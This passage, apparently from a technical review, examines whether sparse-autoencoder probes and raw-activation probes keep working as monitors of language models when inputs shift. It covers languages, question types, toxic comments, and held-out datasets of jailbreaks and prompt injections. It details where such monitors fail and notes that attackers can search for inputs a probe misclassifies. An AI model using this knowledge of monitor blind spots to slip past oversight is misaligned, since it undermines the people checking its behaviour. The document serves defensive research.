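It's also possible that the concept is simple but the dictionary represents its parts badly. The relevant latents may be unreliable, or an important direction may have no latent at all, so the probe has to approximate it with other latents. Better dictionaries could solve these problems. They would not help if shortcuts have latents as clear as those for genuine signs of harm, because a sparse probe is then not especially likely to use the genuine ones.

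The losses on the reconstructions suggest that missing information explains at least part of the gap. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a similar gap with photographs. A linear classifier on the original representation had an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 with a TopK autoencoder and 0.752 with a ReLU one. But the classifier and the combinations received different supervision, so the autoencoders may not be responsible for the whole gap.

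Evidence from a newer language model fits the idea that some useful concepts are spread over many latents. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained a probe on the one-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 to distinguish prompts that test the model from prompts typical of ordinary use. It then compared the probe's direction w with the direction d of each latent, using cosine similarity:

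cos(w, d) = w·d / (‖w‖ ‖d‖)

The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The probe made good predictions, but no latent had a similarity above 0.20 in either direction, so none was close to a match. Most of the latents with the largest differences between the two kinds of prompt responded to formatting, so a sparse probe that selected latents by those differences would have included many features that have little to do with testing.

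With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will also match almost any concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze important parts of autoencoders at random values during training. Probes limited to the single best latent did about as well on these autoencoders as on fully trained ones. For example, if an unrelated latent has a one in 10,000 chance of separating a small training set well, a dictionary of 131,000 latents will contain about 13 that do, and there is no reason to expect those 13 to keep working on data from a new source.

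### A "living room" latent that fails in French

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight tasks, each with 300 new examples that differed from the training data. In three tasks, the probe had to detect a phrase such as "living room" or "social security" in English sentences, and the new examples were in another language. In three more, it had to classify historical figures, for example by whether they were politicians, and the new examples altered the names or used cartoon characters instead. The last two tasks used existing, more extreme versions of standard tests of grammar and logical implication.

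Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression on raw activations with one SAE probe and did not use validation scores to select a method. Validation examples from the old source couldn't have shown which method would do better on the new one. SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression, and the researchers considered two possible causes. The probes might have used latents for shortcuts, or relevant latents that stopped working when the inputs changed.

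To look for shortcuts, they examined eight latents for each of three tasks on which the SAE probes had done badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to rank likely shortcuts lower. On the living-room task, o1 ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and a latent for scientific equipment last.

Keeping only the top latent instead of all eight increased the AUROC on new inputs by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for logical implication. Kantamneni and colleagues are inconsistent about the third task, recognising politicians, because they report an increase of 0.077 after removing latents but conclude that all eight are needed. The improvements were much smaller than the drop from familiar to new inputs, so they concluded that shortcuts weren't the main cause of the drop.

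The living-room latent itself was unreliable. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each translation. It was most active on the English phrase and did not activate on the French one.

A simple formula shows how bad an AUROC of 0.64 is for such a latent. Suppose it fires on a share a of the sentences that contain the phrase and a share b of those that don't, always with the same strength. Then

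AUROC = ½ + (a − b)/2

An AUROC of 0.99 requires a difference of 98 percentage points between a and b. An AUROC of 0.64 requires only 28 points, so the latent might fire on 28% of the French sentences about living rooms and none of the others. A latent that never fired would score 0.5, so this one must have responded to something in the French sentences, though not to the phrase.

More English labels would not have revealed the problem, and neither would the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", which does not specify a language. Logistic regression on raw activations may do better because it can combine many directions, including some that the language model uses for the same meaning in both languages.

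Newer dictionaries for a larger model have the same weakness. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) studied the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues released for it. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one to the other without changing the words. Karne recorded which latents were active at the last token of 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian.

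To find latents that respond to meaning, Karne selected those active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, then kept only those whose descriptions were about content. These latents should also fire on the Serbian version, but they missed it up to four times as often as they missed reworded English sentences. They also missed Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin letters. The factor of four is an upper limit because Karne chose the latents using the English and Russian versions of the same sentences, which favors those languages. The comparison between alphabets doesn't have this problem.

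Many latents did carry over between languages. Karne measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. The average was 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each text has 15 active latents, a paraphrase pair shares about eight and an unrelated pair three or four. Some latents would therefore make good multilingual detectors, but an operator can't tell which ones from their descriptions and has to test candidates in every language that matters.

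### Recognising questions that have no answer

Detecting a phrase in another language is still a fairly concrete task. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose a more abstract one: telling whether a question can be answered. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard dataset in which each question follows a passage that may or may not contain the answer. They tested the probes on four other datasets:

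- questions about other short passages
- yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations, some with a variable that has no value
- questions about the age of a person, who is either a famous actor or someone with an invented name

The information needed to determine the correct answer differs between datasets. In the last dataset, the text doesn't contain it, so the model has to recognise the actor.

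Heindrich and colleagues used a chat version of Gemma 2 and fitted a probe to one latent at a time, using its value at the last token. On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80% accurate, compared with 85% to 90% for a raw-activation probe. Results on the other datasets varied widely. At the later of the two layers tested, some latents did well on the questions about actors, where the raw-activation probe did badly. A few latents matched the raw-activation probe on the other short passages, and both methods did well on equations. But the latents did badly on the yes-or-no questions, and performance was generally worse at the earlier layer.

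The result for the actors is the best evidence in this study that a latent can transfer where a raw-activation probe fails. But it depends on hindsight, because someone who only has SQuAD can't tell which of the promising latents will work on actors. Suppose ten latents do equally well on the training data, and each one's accuracy on new data is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 90%. The best of the ten will average about 86%, but an operator who has to pick one at random will average only 70%.

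Similarly, Heindrich and colleagues found a latent with an accuracy above 80% for every dataset when they searched on each one separately. The dictionary therefore contained good latents for every dataset, but a search on SQuAD often missed them. Groups of up to five latents did better than the best single latent on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets.

The raw-activation probe was also unreliable. When Heindrich and colleagues trained it ten times on different random samples of SQuAD, the resulting directions were similar, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Comparing one latent with one raw-activation probe can therefore wrongly favor either one.

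The choice of training data mattered at least as much as the choice of probe. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD could make both methods much worse. Each unanswerable question in the yes-or-no dataset came from pairing a passage with a question from a similar example, so the training data contained only one kind of unanswerable question. Neither method was sensitive to the wording of the instructions before each SQuAD question, across five versions.

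### Toxic comments in five languages

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most optimistic of the four studies. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments in one language and applied it to comments in another. They used the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and its chat version.

The classifier used every latent, each reduced to 1 or 0 according to its total over the whole text:

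F_i = 1 if Σ_t z_{t,i} > 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a latent for insults has activations of 0, 0.7 and 0.6 on three tokens. The total of 1.3 passes the threshold, so the classifier receives a 1, as it would if the total were 13. This makes the classifier less sensitive to how strongly a latent fires, but long texts have more tokens that can push the total past the threshold.

The table gives F1 scores for the chat model. It also shows how many of an English classifier's 20 most important latents were in the top 20 for the other language. These overlap counts are approximate because they come from averaged Jaccard scores.

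| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the same language | Shared latents among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.97 | 8 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 0.93 | 7 |
| German | 0.72 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.86 | 3 |

The classifier transferred well to Russian but poorly to Chinese. If the scores are averages over the toxic and harmless classes, as elsewhere in the paper, random guessing on balanced data would give about 0.50, so 0.60 isn't much better than chance. Transfer was better for languages that shared more of the important latents with English, but four languages are too few to establish a pattern.

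Translating the texts into English left the scores the same to two decimal places, at 0.90 for Russian and 0.60 for Chinese. The paper isn't entirely clear about how the classifiers used on the translated texts were trained. If they were the English classifiers, language probably wasn't the main obstacle, because translation should have helped if it was. The comments may instead have differed in subject, or the people who labelled them may have had different standards for what counts as toxic.

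The latents transferred reasonably well, but on average no better than raw activations. The paper's appendix compares the two at three layers of both models, with original and translated texts, and the average F1 across those twelve combinations is 0.769 for both. The latents had higher peak scores, which is partly why Gallifant and colleagues recommend them, but the latents' scores also varied more. Small sets of latents chosen by the gap between class averages had a higher average F1 than the full set and varied less. Someone who can't check the results in a new language should probably care more about the average than the peak.

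*Qwen-Scope* used the same collection of comments with newer models and dictionaries. It flagged toxic text using a rule based on a few latents instead of training a classifier. It reports that some of these latents transferred surprisingly well from English to other languages, and that several languages shared some directions related to toxicity. These results support the idea that certain latents represent toxicity in general, but leave open whether a simple probe would transfer even better.

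### Reconciling the four studies

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different kinds of SAE probe against different baselines.

| Study | What changed | Latents used | Tokens read by the SAE probe | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | sources and disguises | 1 to 50 | maximum over all tokens, or one fixed token | AUROC |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | language, names, difficulty | a selected subset | last token | AUROC |
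| Heindrich and colleagues | subject and type of question | mostly 1 | last token | accuracy |
| Gallifant and colleagues | language and source | all | sum over all tokens | F1 |

Gallifant and colleagues pooled the latents over the whole comment, while their raw-activation baseline read only the last token and could miss an insult near the start. Smith and colleagues found that taking the maximum over all tokens was only slightly better than reading the marker that ends the user's message. They suspect that the language model had already gathered the information about harmful intent at that marker. If so, pooling would help a lot with toxic comments and very little with harmful requests, even with equally good dictionaries.

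Bricken and colleagues' favourable result on translated and encoded prompts is also hard to interpret, because their baseline, a probe on pooled raw activations, was weak. Smith and colleagues speculate that attention pooling, a stronger baseline, would do well on their own task. None of these four studies tested attention pooling on data from a new source.

A probe on a single latent fails completely if that latent doesn't fire in a new language, while a probe on thousands can still use the others. If each of ten relevant latents had a 40% chance of missing a French sentence, independently of the others, all ten would miss it only about once in 10,000 sentences. This may be one reason Gallifant and colleagues found that the full set of latents did about as well as raw activations. But latents chosen on the same data often fail together, which would explain why Heindrich and colleagues found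 that using groups of latents didn't help. Using every latent also gives up the original reason for a sparse probe.

Differences in training data might explain why raw-activation probes transferred almost perfectly in Smith and colleagues' study but erratically in Heindrich and colleagues' study, although the tasks also differ in difficulty. Smith and colleagues trained on requests disguised in several ways, including harmless requests with alarming text, which make a probe less likely to rely on tone. Heindrich and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, which made the probe more likely to learn a direction specific to that dataset instead of a general one. If the training data does explain the difference, varied training data may improve a monitor's accuracy on new inputs more than a dictionary would.

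If a new data source shifts every score by the same amount, accuracy and F1 can drop sharply because they depend on a threshold, but AUROC doesn't change. This may be why the raw-activation probe did badly on questions about actors, and if so, a new threshold would have fixed it. For the same reason, the AUROC of 0.999 on harmful requests doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on the old data would have worked on the new data.

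Dictionaries have improved since these studies, but it isn't clear that probes have benefited much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced autoencoders that clearly outperformed earlier ones on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. On the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, they did only marginally better. That comparison was between autoencoders, so it doesn't show how the new ones would do against raw activations on unfamiliar inputs.

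Larger language models may help more. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used latents to label properties of texts and compared a dictionary for a 70-billion-parameter model with one for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The larger model's latents were more accurate on data similar to the dictionary's training data and about as accurate as the smaller model's on other data. Their scores were similar across three quite different datasets, which suggests that latents can stay fairly accurate when the subject changes. Neither this study nor the 2026 ones repeated the harmful-intent comparison on a newer model, so the most direct evidence on that task still comes from Gemma 2.

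## Shortcuts in the training data, and using features to find them

Developers often build a monitor's training set by combining public datasets, many of which contain only one class. For example, a collection of old company emails contains only harmless text, and a collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) contains only malicious text. A probe trained on both can get every label right by recognising which collection a prompt came from, without learning to recognise an attack.

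Suppose a probe is trained on 1,000 harmless emails and 1,000 malicious role-play prompts. It could classify all 2,000 correctly by detecting only subject lines. But an email that hides an instruction to forward the user's passwords also has a subject line, so the probe would classify it as harmless.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a probe's test score depends on training it on the same datasets it is tested on. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, direct requests for harmful content, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as an email. Two datasets shared a password and instructions, so Fomin merged them for this test. Of the resulting 17,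 six were entirely malicious, five entirely harmless and six mixed.

The main probe was a logistic regression on raw activations. Fomin first tested it by cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. The second test, leave-one-dataset-out, trains on 16 datasets and tests on the remaining one, repeating until each dataset has been left out once. The table gives the AUROC for both tests.

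| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

At an AUROC of 0.996, the probe puts about one in 250 malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with about one in 11 at 0.912.

Single-class datasets explain only part of the drop. One mixed dataset, known by its uploader's name, jayavibhav, is half malicious, so recognising the source doesn't help a probe predict the label. The Llama probe's accuracy on it still fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training. When trained on the dataset, the probe had probably learned quirks that separate the two classes only there. On another mixed dataset, SafeGuard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

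Part of the drop in AUROC may come from shifts in scores between probes. The figure of 0.912 pools scores from 17 probes, each trained with a different dataset left out. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC can fall even if each probe ranks its own test prompts perfectly. Such shifts would still be a problem for an operator who uses a single threshold. The best threshold for the Llama probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on jayavibhav.

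The pooled score also hides large differences between datasets. The Llama probe caught 91% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. InjecAgent contains attacks placed in a tool's output, such as a shopping site's reply. The probe caught 99% of these on the eight-billion-parameter Llama and none on the smallest Qwen. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a related problem in standard benchmarks of distribution shift. Models that do better on familiar data usually seem to do better on new data too, but that pattern can disappear within coherent subsets of the new data.

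A probe's accuracy on a dataset left out of training can still be misleadingly high if a similar dataset remains in training. AdvBench and HarmBench have similar activations, and a probe tested on one has usually been trained on the other. When Fomin removed both from training, accuracy on the pair fell from 71% to 45%.

Even with these losses, the probe caught some attacks that existing tools missed. With its threshold set to flag 3% of prompts in the harmless datasets, it caught 60% of instructions hidden in emails, code or tables. LlamaGuard, a language model that Meta trained as a safety classifier, caught 27% at the same false-alarm rate. LlamaGuard did better on direct harmful requests, catching 97% to the probe's 64%. When false alarms were cut to 0.4%, the probe caught only about 20% of jailbreaks and hidden instructions.

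### SAE probes on datasets left out of training

For Llama, Fomin also trained a probe on all 131,072 latents of a public dictionary. Its AUROC on datasets left out of training was 0.838, well below the 0.912 for a probe on raw activations. A small neural network on raw activations scored about as low, at 0.841.

Most of the accuracy gap between the probes on SAE latents and raw activations comes from one dataset, BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables. It supplies 15,000 of the prompts, of which the raw-activation probe classified 63% correctly and the SAE probe only 26%. That difference accounts for about 5.3 of the 7.3 percentage points between their overall accuracies. The SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets. The BIPIA result also depends heavily on the layer. A raw-activation probe classified only 14% of the prompts correctly at layer 25, compared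 with 63% at layer 31.

On Gemma 3, the SAE probe was more accurate overall, at 76.2% against 68.3% for raw activations. This is one of the few favourable results for latents on new sources, and it comes from a newer and larger model than most of the others. But the raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.920 on Gemma, slightly higher than on Llama, where its accuracy was 81.8%, so on Gemma it apparently ranked prompts well but had a badly placed threshold. Fomin gives no AUROC for Gemma's SAE probe, so its higher accuracy may reflect better ranking or only scores that happened to suit the threshold of 0.5.

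Dictionaries may even make shortcuts easier to learn. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with latents and 86.4% with raw activations from the same layer, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The latents seem to make information about the source easier for a classifier to use.

### A retention score for each latent

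To find the latents that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared their weights before and after leaving each dataset out. Let w_j be the weight of latent j in the probe trained on everything, and w_j(without i) its weight when dataset i is missing. The retention score is

r_j = min over i of w_j(without i) / w_j

A score near 1 means that the latent keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A low score means that the weight depends on at least one dataset.

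| | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of stable latent | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9 |
| Weight of shortcut latent | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 |

If the second latent's weight without C were −0.3, its score would be −0.2. Removing C from the training data would then change the latent from evidence of an attack to evidence against one. Of the 200 latents with the largest weights on Llama, 21 changed sign this way.

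Fomin counted a latent as a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. Of the top 50 latents, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share was 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Comparing only how often a latent fires on malicious and harmless prompts would have missed some of these shortcuts. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they looked like useful detectors of attacks. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was missing.

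But a low score doesn't prove that a latent is useless on new inputs. Nearly all the password-extraction attempts came from one dataset, Mosscap, which accounted for six of the shortcuts. A latent that genuinely detects these attempts would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, because the probe would have almost no examples of them left to learn from. Weight can also shift between latents that fire on much the same prompts when the data change.

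Fomin also uses the score to adjust explanations of a probe's decisions. If latent j has activation z_j, it adds z_j·w_j to the probe's score. The adjusted contribution is

z_j · w_j · r_j

When both latents have an activation of 1, the adjustment reduces the stable latent's contribution from 2.0 to 1.8 and the shortcut latent's from 1.5 to 0.3. The adjustment changed the list of the 20 most important latents for 98% of 1,000 prompts, but nobody has tested whether people find the new lists more useful. It also makes an explanation less faithful to the probe, which still uses the shortcut at full strength, and someone investigating a false alarm would want to see the shortcut's full contribution.

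### Why the usual remedies failed

Removing all 14 shortcut latents from the Llama probe lowered its average AUROC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other latents carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these latents cause the gap between familiar and new datasets.

Researchers have developed several general methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data. Fomin tried six of them on Llama and tried setting the shortcut latents to zero on Gemma.

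| Remedy | Change in accuracy on datasets left out of training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalise representations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by 1/(size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1/√(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
| Give each type of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0 to −0.1 |
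| Set 22 shortcut latents to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The gain from the first remedy was unstable between runs, and Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, so better settings may exist. But none of these changes is large compared with the losses on jayavibhav or HarmBench.

Removing directions is the most informative failure. If v_1 to v_16 are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activation is

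h′ = h − Σ (v_k·h) v_k

so a probe can no longer use anything that lies along them. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Removing the 16 that best identified the dataset raised accuracy on one set of malicious emails by 21 percentage points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. The probe had evidently been using some of those directions to recognise real attacks. About 9% of its weight vector lay within them, compared with the 16/4,096, or 0.4%, that one would expect by chance.

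This overlap is easy to understand for InjecAgent, whose prompts contain tool output. Tool output helps identify the dataset, but an instruction inside it is also what makes the prompt an attack. A method that removes everything typical of the dataset therefore also removes information about the attack. More varied data, such as harmless prompts with tool output, could separate the two.

### Reading latents to find faults in the data

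A person who knows about a shortcut can often remove it from the data, and readable latents can help to find it. Researchers list the latents whose average values differ most between the two classes and read the text that activates them. Smith and colleagues found the question-mark latent in their early data this way, as well as prompts that ended in brackets. They say that without a dictionary they might never have noticed the question marks except by reading the data.

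They corrected these faults before comparing probes, so the raw-activation probe also learned from the cleaned data. Its near-perfect score on new sources is therefore partly due to the dictionary used to find the faults, even though it outperformed the dictionary-based probe. The dictionary can come from a different model than the one being monitored, because the faults are in the text. A developer can look for them with a small open model and then train the probe on a larger one.

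Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. A single latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Since the probes read only the last token, this difference alone could separate many of the texts. The latent's automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so anyone who read only the description would have missed the problem.

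Another latent, whose description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, was the best at recognising each of three news topics, with an AUROC of about 0.99 for each. It also scored 1.00 on a task about whether a text was short, which suggests that it responded to length and that text length also differed by news topic. Some cases are less clear. The best latent for recognising questions about causes responded to questions beginning with "Why". That pattern is relevant to the task, but the latent would miss a question phrased as "What led to the fire?"

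Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that simple baselines can also find such faults. For the ChatGPT data, they ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. Apart from the marker that begins each text and the letter Q, the top ten were almost all punctuation, which would have led anyone who looked at the list to suspect the full stops. Smith and colleagues accept that this method would probably have revealed the question marks in their data too, though they didn't try it.

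In the ChatGPT case, however, the researchers already knew what the latent had shown them, and a list of punctuation is easier to interpret if you already suspect punctuation. A fair test would be to give one group of people the latents and another the probe's top tokens, and count how many planted faults each group finds. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that dictionaries have some advantages here. Public websites already show the text on which each latent fires, and a probe on several latents can reveal several patterns separately, while an ordinary probe combines them into one score.

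### Sentences with the wrong label

Latents can also help find wrong labels. CoLA is a standard dataset of English sentences that people have labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, with an AUROC of 0.76. They read the sentences where the latent disagreed with the labels, and many of the labels looked wrong. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical.

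Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer was treated as correct. It differed from CoLA's label for 25% of them. This probably overestimates the labeling errors, since an earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement. For example, the models rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which uses an emphatic word order that English allows.

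Kantamneni and colleagues found the same fault with an ordinary logistic regression probe. They listed the sentences labelled grammatical that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical, and most of these, too, had clear grammatical errors. "An example of these substances be tobacco" was on both this list and the list from the latent.

The latent did have one apparent advantage. On the sentences where the models disagreed with CoLA, it was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was in turn much more accurate than logistic regression. A probe trained on wrong labels learns to reproduce some of them, and a single latent has little room to do so. But this comparison favours any classifier that departs from the labels. If a is its accuracy on the correctly labelled sentences and m its accuracy on the mislabelled ones, its overall accuracy is

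0.75a + 0.25m

CoLA's labels are right for 75% of the sentences and wrong for the other 25%. A classifier that gets 60% of the mislabelled sentences right can match that accuracy by getting only 80% of the others right. All the methods had about the same overall accuracy as CoLA's labels, so the latent's gains on the mislabelled sentences were offset by losses on the others. The latent would be useful for choosing sentences to check by hand, but it didn't identify grammatical sentences more accurately than the labels overall.

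### Removing suspicious latents from a probe

A developer could remove latents that look like shortcuts instead of correcting the data. Kantamneni and colleagues did this by having o1 rank latents by their descriptions, and it helped slightly on two of three tasks. According to the appendix of their preprint, pruning failed on the third task, recognising politicians, so the increase reported in the main text was almost certainly a decrease.

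The results for individual latents show why the ranking is hard to rely on. The table lists these results for the living-room task, with the latents in the order o1 gave.

| Latent's description, shortened | AUROC in English | AUROC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, particularly indoor ones | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
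| Places and attractions, as in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Scientific experiments and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The engineering latent looks like a real shortcut, because it was second best in English but no better than guessing in French. A developer who removed it because of its description would have been right. But the latent for scientific equipment, which o1 ranked last, had the highest score in French. The rank correlation between o1's order and the French scores is about 0.17 with that latent included and 0.75 without it. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the latent's description may be wrong or that the French test set has a quirk.

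The test was also easier than a developer's task in one respect, because o1 was told how the new inputs would differ from the old ones, which developers of a monitor rarely know in advance. If it was warned about translation, for example, it could give a lower rank to latents that depend on English.

Pruning has worked better when the shortcut is already known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a benchmark, based on a method called SHIFT, in which researchers train a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

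The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* examined the dataset of short biographies used to test that method. Switching off ten latents at the start of the language model, before any layer has combined information from different words, worked better than switching off all 45 relevant later ones. Deleting the gendered words from the biased training data and fitting a new probe also removed the bias. The post blames the simplicity of the dataset, not the method. Removing a shortcut that consists of a few words doesn't require a dictionary of features, and deleting the words helps any kind of probe, not only one that reads latents.

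## Why new combinations of known concepts cause errors

The gendered words were easy to delete because everyone knew they were the shortcut. Developers of a monitor usually don't know how later inputs will differ from the training data, so they would like a guarantee that covers any difference. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a classic result of this kind. It limits a classifier's error on a new source of data:

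new error ≤ old error + ½D + J

The old error is the share of training-source inputs that the probe gets wrong. D is the distance between the two sources, and J is the error of the best probe for both sources together.

### What the bound means for a probe

D is based on how often two linear probes disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all possible pairs of probes. If two probes disagree on 1% of English requests but on 41% of French ones, D is at least 0.8. It is hard to tell these probes apart using labelled English examples, yet at least one of them must be wrong on more than 20% of the French requests.

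J is the lowest total error, on old and new inputs combined, that any one probe can reach. If no single direction separates harmful from harmless requests in both English and French, J is large, and we can't expect training on English alone to produce a good probe for French.

The proof compares the trained probe with a reference, which is the best probe for both sources. On new inputs, the trained probe can be wrong only where the reference is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½D higher on new inputs than on old ones, and on old inputs they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. With an old error of 2%, a ½D of 40% and a J of 3%, the new error could be as high as 45%.

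Estimating D requires only an unlabeled sample from each source. Ben-David and colleagues show that a simpler version of it depends on how well a classifier can tell the sources apart. If a linear classifier mistakes 2% of old inputs for new ones and 2% of new inputs for old, D is at least 2(1 − 0.04) = 1.92. The bound on the error is then at least 96%, which is too high to be useful.

Most pairs of sources are probably this easy to tell apart, since language, length and formatting all help. Fomin's classifier usually identified which dataset a prompt came from, but probes still ranked prompts fairly well on datasets left out of training. So when D is large, a probe may fail but won't necessarily. By the paper's formula, the estimate for a linear probe on 4,096 entries also needs about 260 million unlabelled inputs from each source for sampling error to add less than 0.1 to the bound.

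For a monitor, the bigger problem is that D and J both depend on the new inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a spam filter is adapted to a new user whose unlabelled email is available. But nobody has a sample of an attack that hasn't been invented yet, so D could be anything up to its maximum of 2, and the bound gives no guarantee. Once the probe is trained, an attacker can also search for inputs it gets wrong.

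A few labelled examples from the new source help. Suppose a developer trains the probe to minimise α · (new error) + (1 − α) · (old error). This weighted error differs from the new error by at most

(1 − α)(½D + J)

so setting α to 0.8 reduces the effect of the distance to a fifth. The catch is that a high α makes the result depend heavily on a small, noisy sample.

The bound applies to every kind of change, so it can't be used to identify which changes are dangerous. Identifying them requires some assumption about how language models represent concepts.

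### Representing a concept and recovering it

Barin-Pacela and colleagues start from the usual assumption that each concept adds its own direction to the activation:

h = Wz

The paper uses y for the activation h. The vector z lists the true strengths of all the concepts, most of them zero, and each column of W is one concept's direction. An autoencoder's latents are estimates of z. With more concepts than entries in h, infinitely many values of z would produce the same activation, and only sparsity can identify the right one.

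Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that researchers often treat linear representation and linear accessibility as the same claim. Linear representation means that h = Wz. This does not guarantee linear accessibility, which means that, for every concept, some linear probe can read its strength from h.

The difference comes from interference. Let a_j be the direction of concept j, and let b_i be the probe for concept i. The probe's output is

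b_i·h = z_i(b_i·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j(b_i·a_j)

A probe's reading for a concept is the sum of that concept's signal and interference from the other active concepts. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 99 other concepts are active at full strength and all their overlaps have the same sign, the interference is about 1.5, which is larger than a signal of 1. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels, leaving about 0.16.

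To rule out the bad case for every combination, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with k², where k is the number of active concepts. For m concepts in total, Garg and colleagues prove that linear recovery needs on the order of

(k²/ln k) · ln(m/k)

dimensions. Nonlinear methods need only about k · ln(m/k), by an older result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, the formulas give about 20,000 dimensions for linear recovery and 920 for nonlinear recovery. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that a typical activation, with 4,096 entries, is long enough for the nonlinear methods but far too short for the linear ones.

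These counts are rough because both formulas leave out a constant factor. In the paper's simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The counts also depend on how many concepts a language model represents and how many are active at one token, and nobody knows either number. With 20 active concepts instead of 100, the linear formula gives about 1,400 dimensions, so an activation of 4,096 entries would be long enough.

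The linear count is also a worst case. It requires probes that work for all million concepts and every possible combination of 100. Adding a threshold and asking only for yes-or-no answers doesn't lower it much. But Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for any one combination and random directions, a number of dimensions proportional to k · ln m is enough with high probability. For a single concept, the chance of an interference above ε is at most

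2 · exp(−dε²/(2k))

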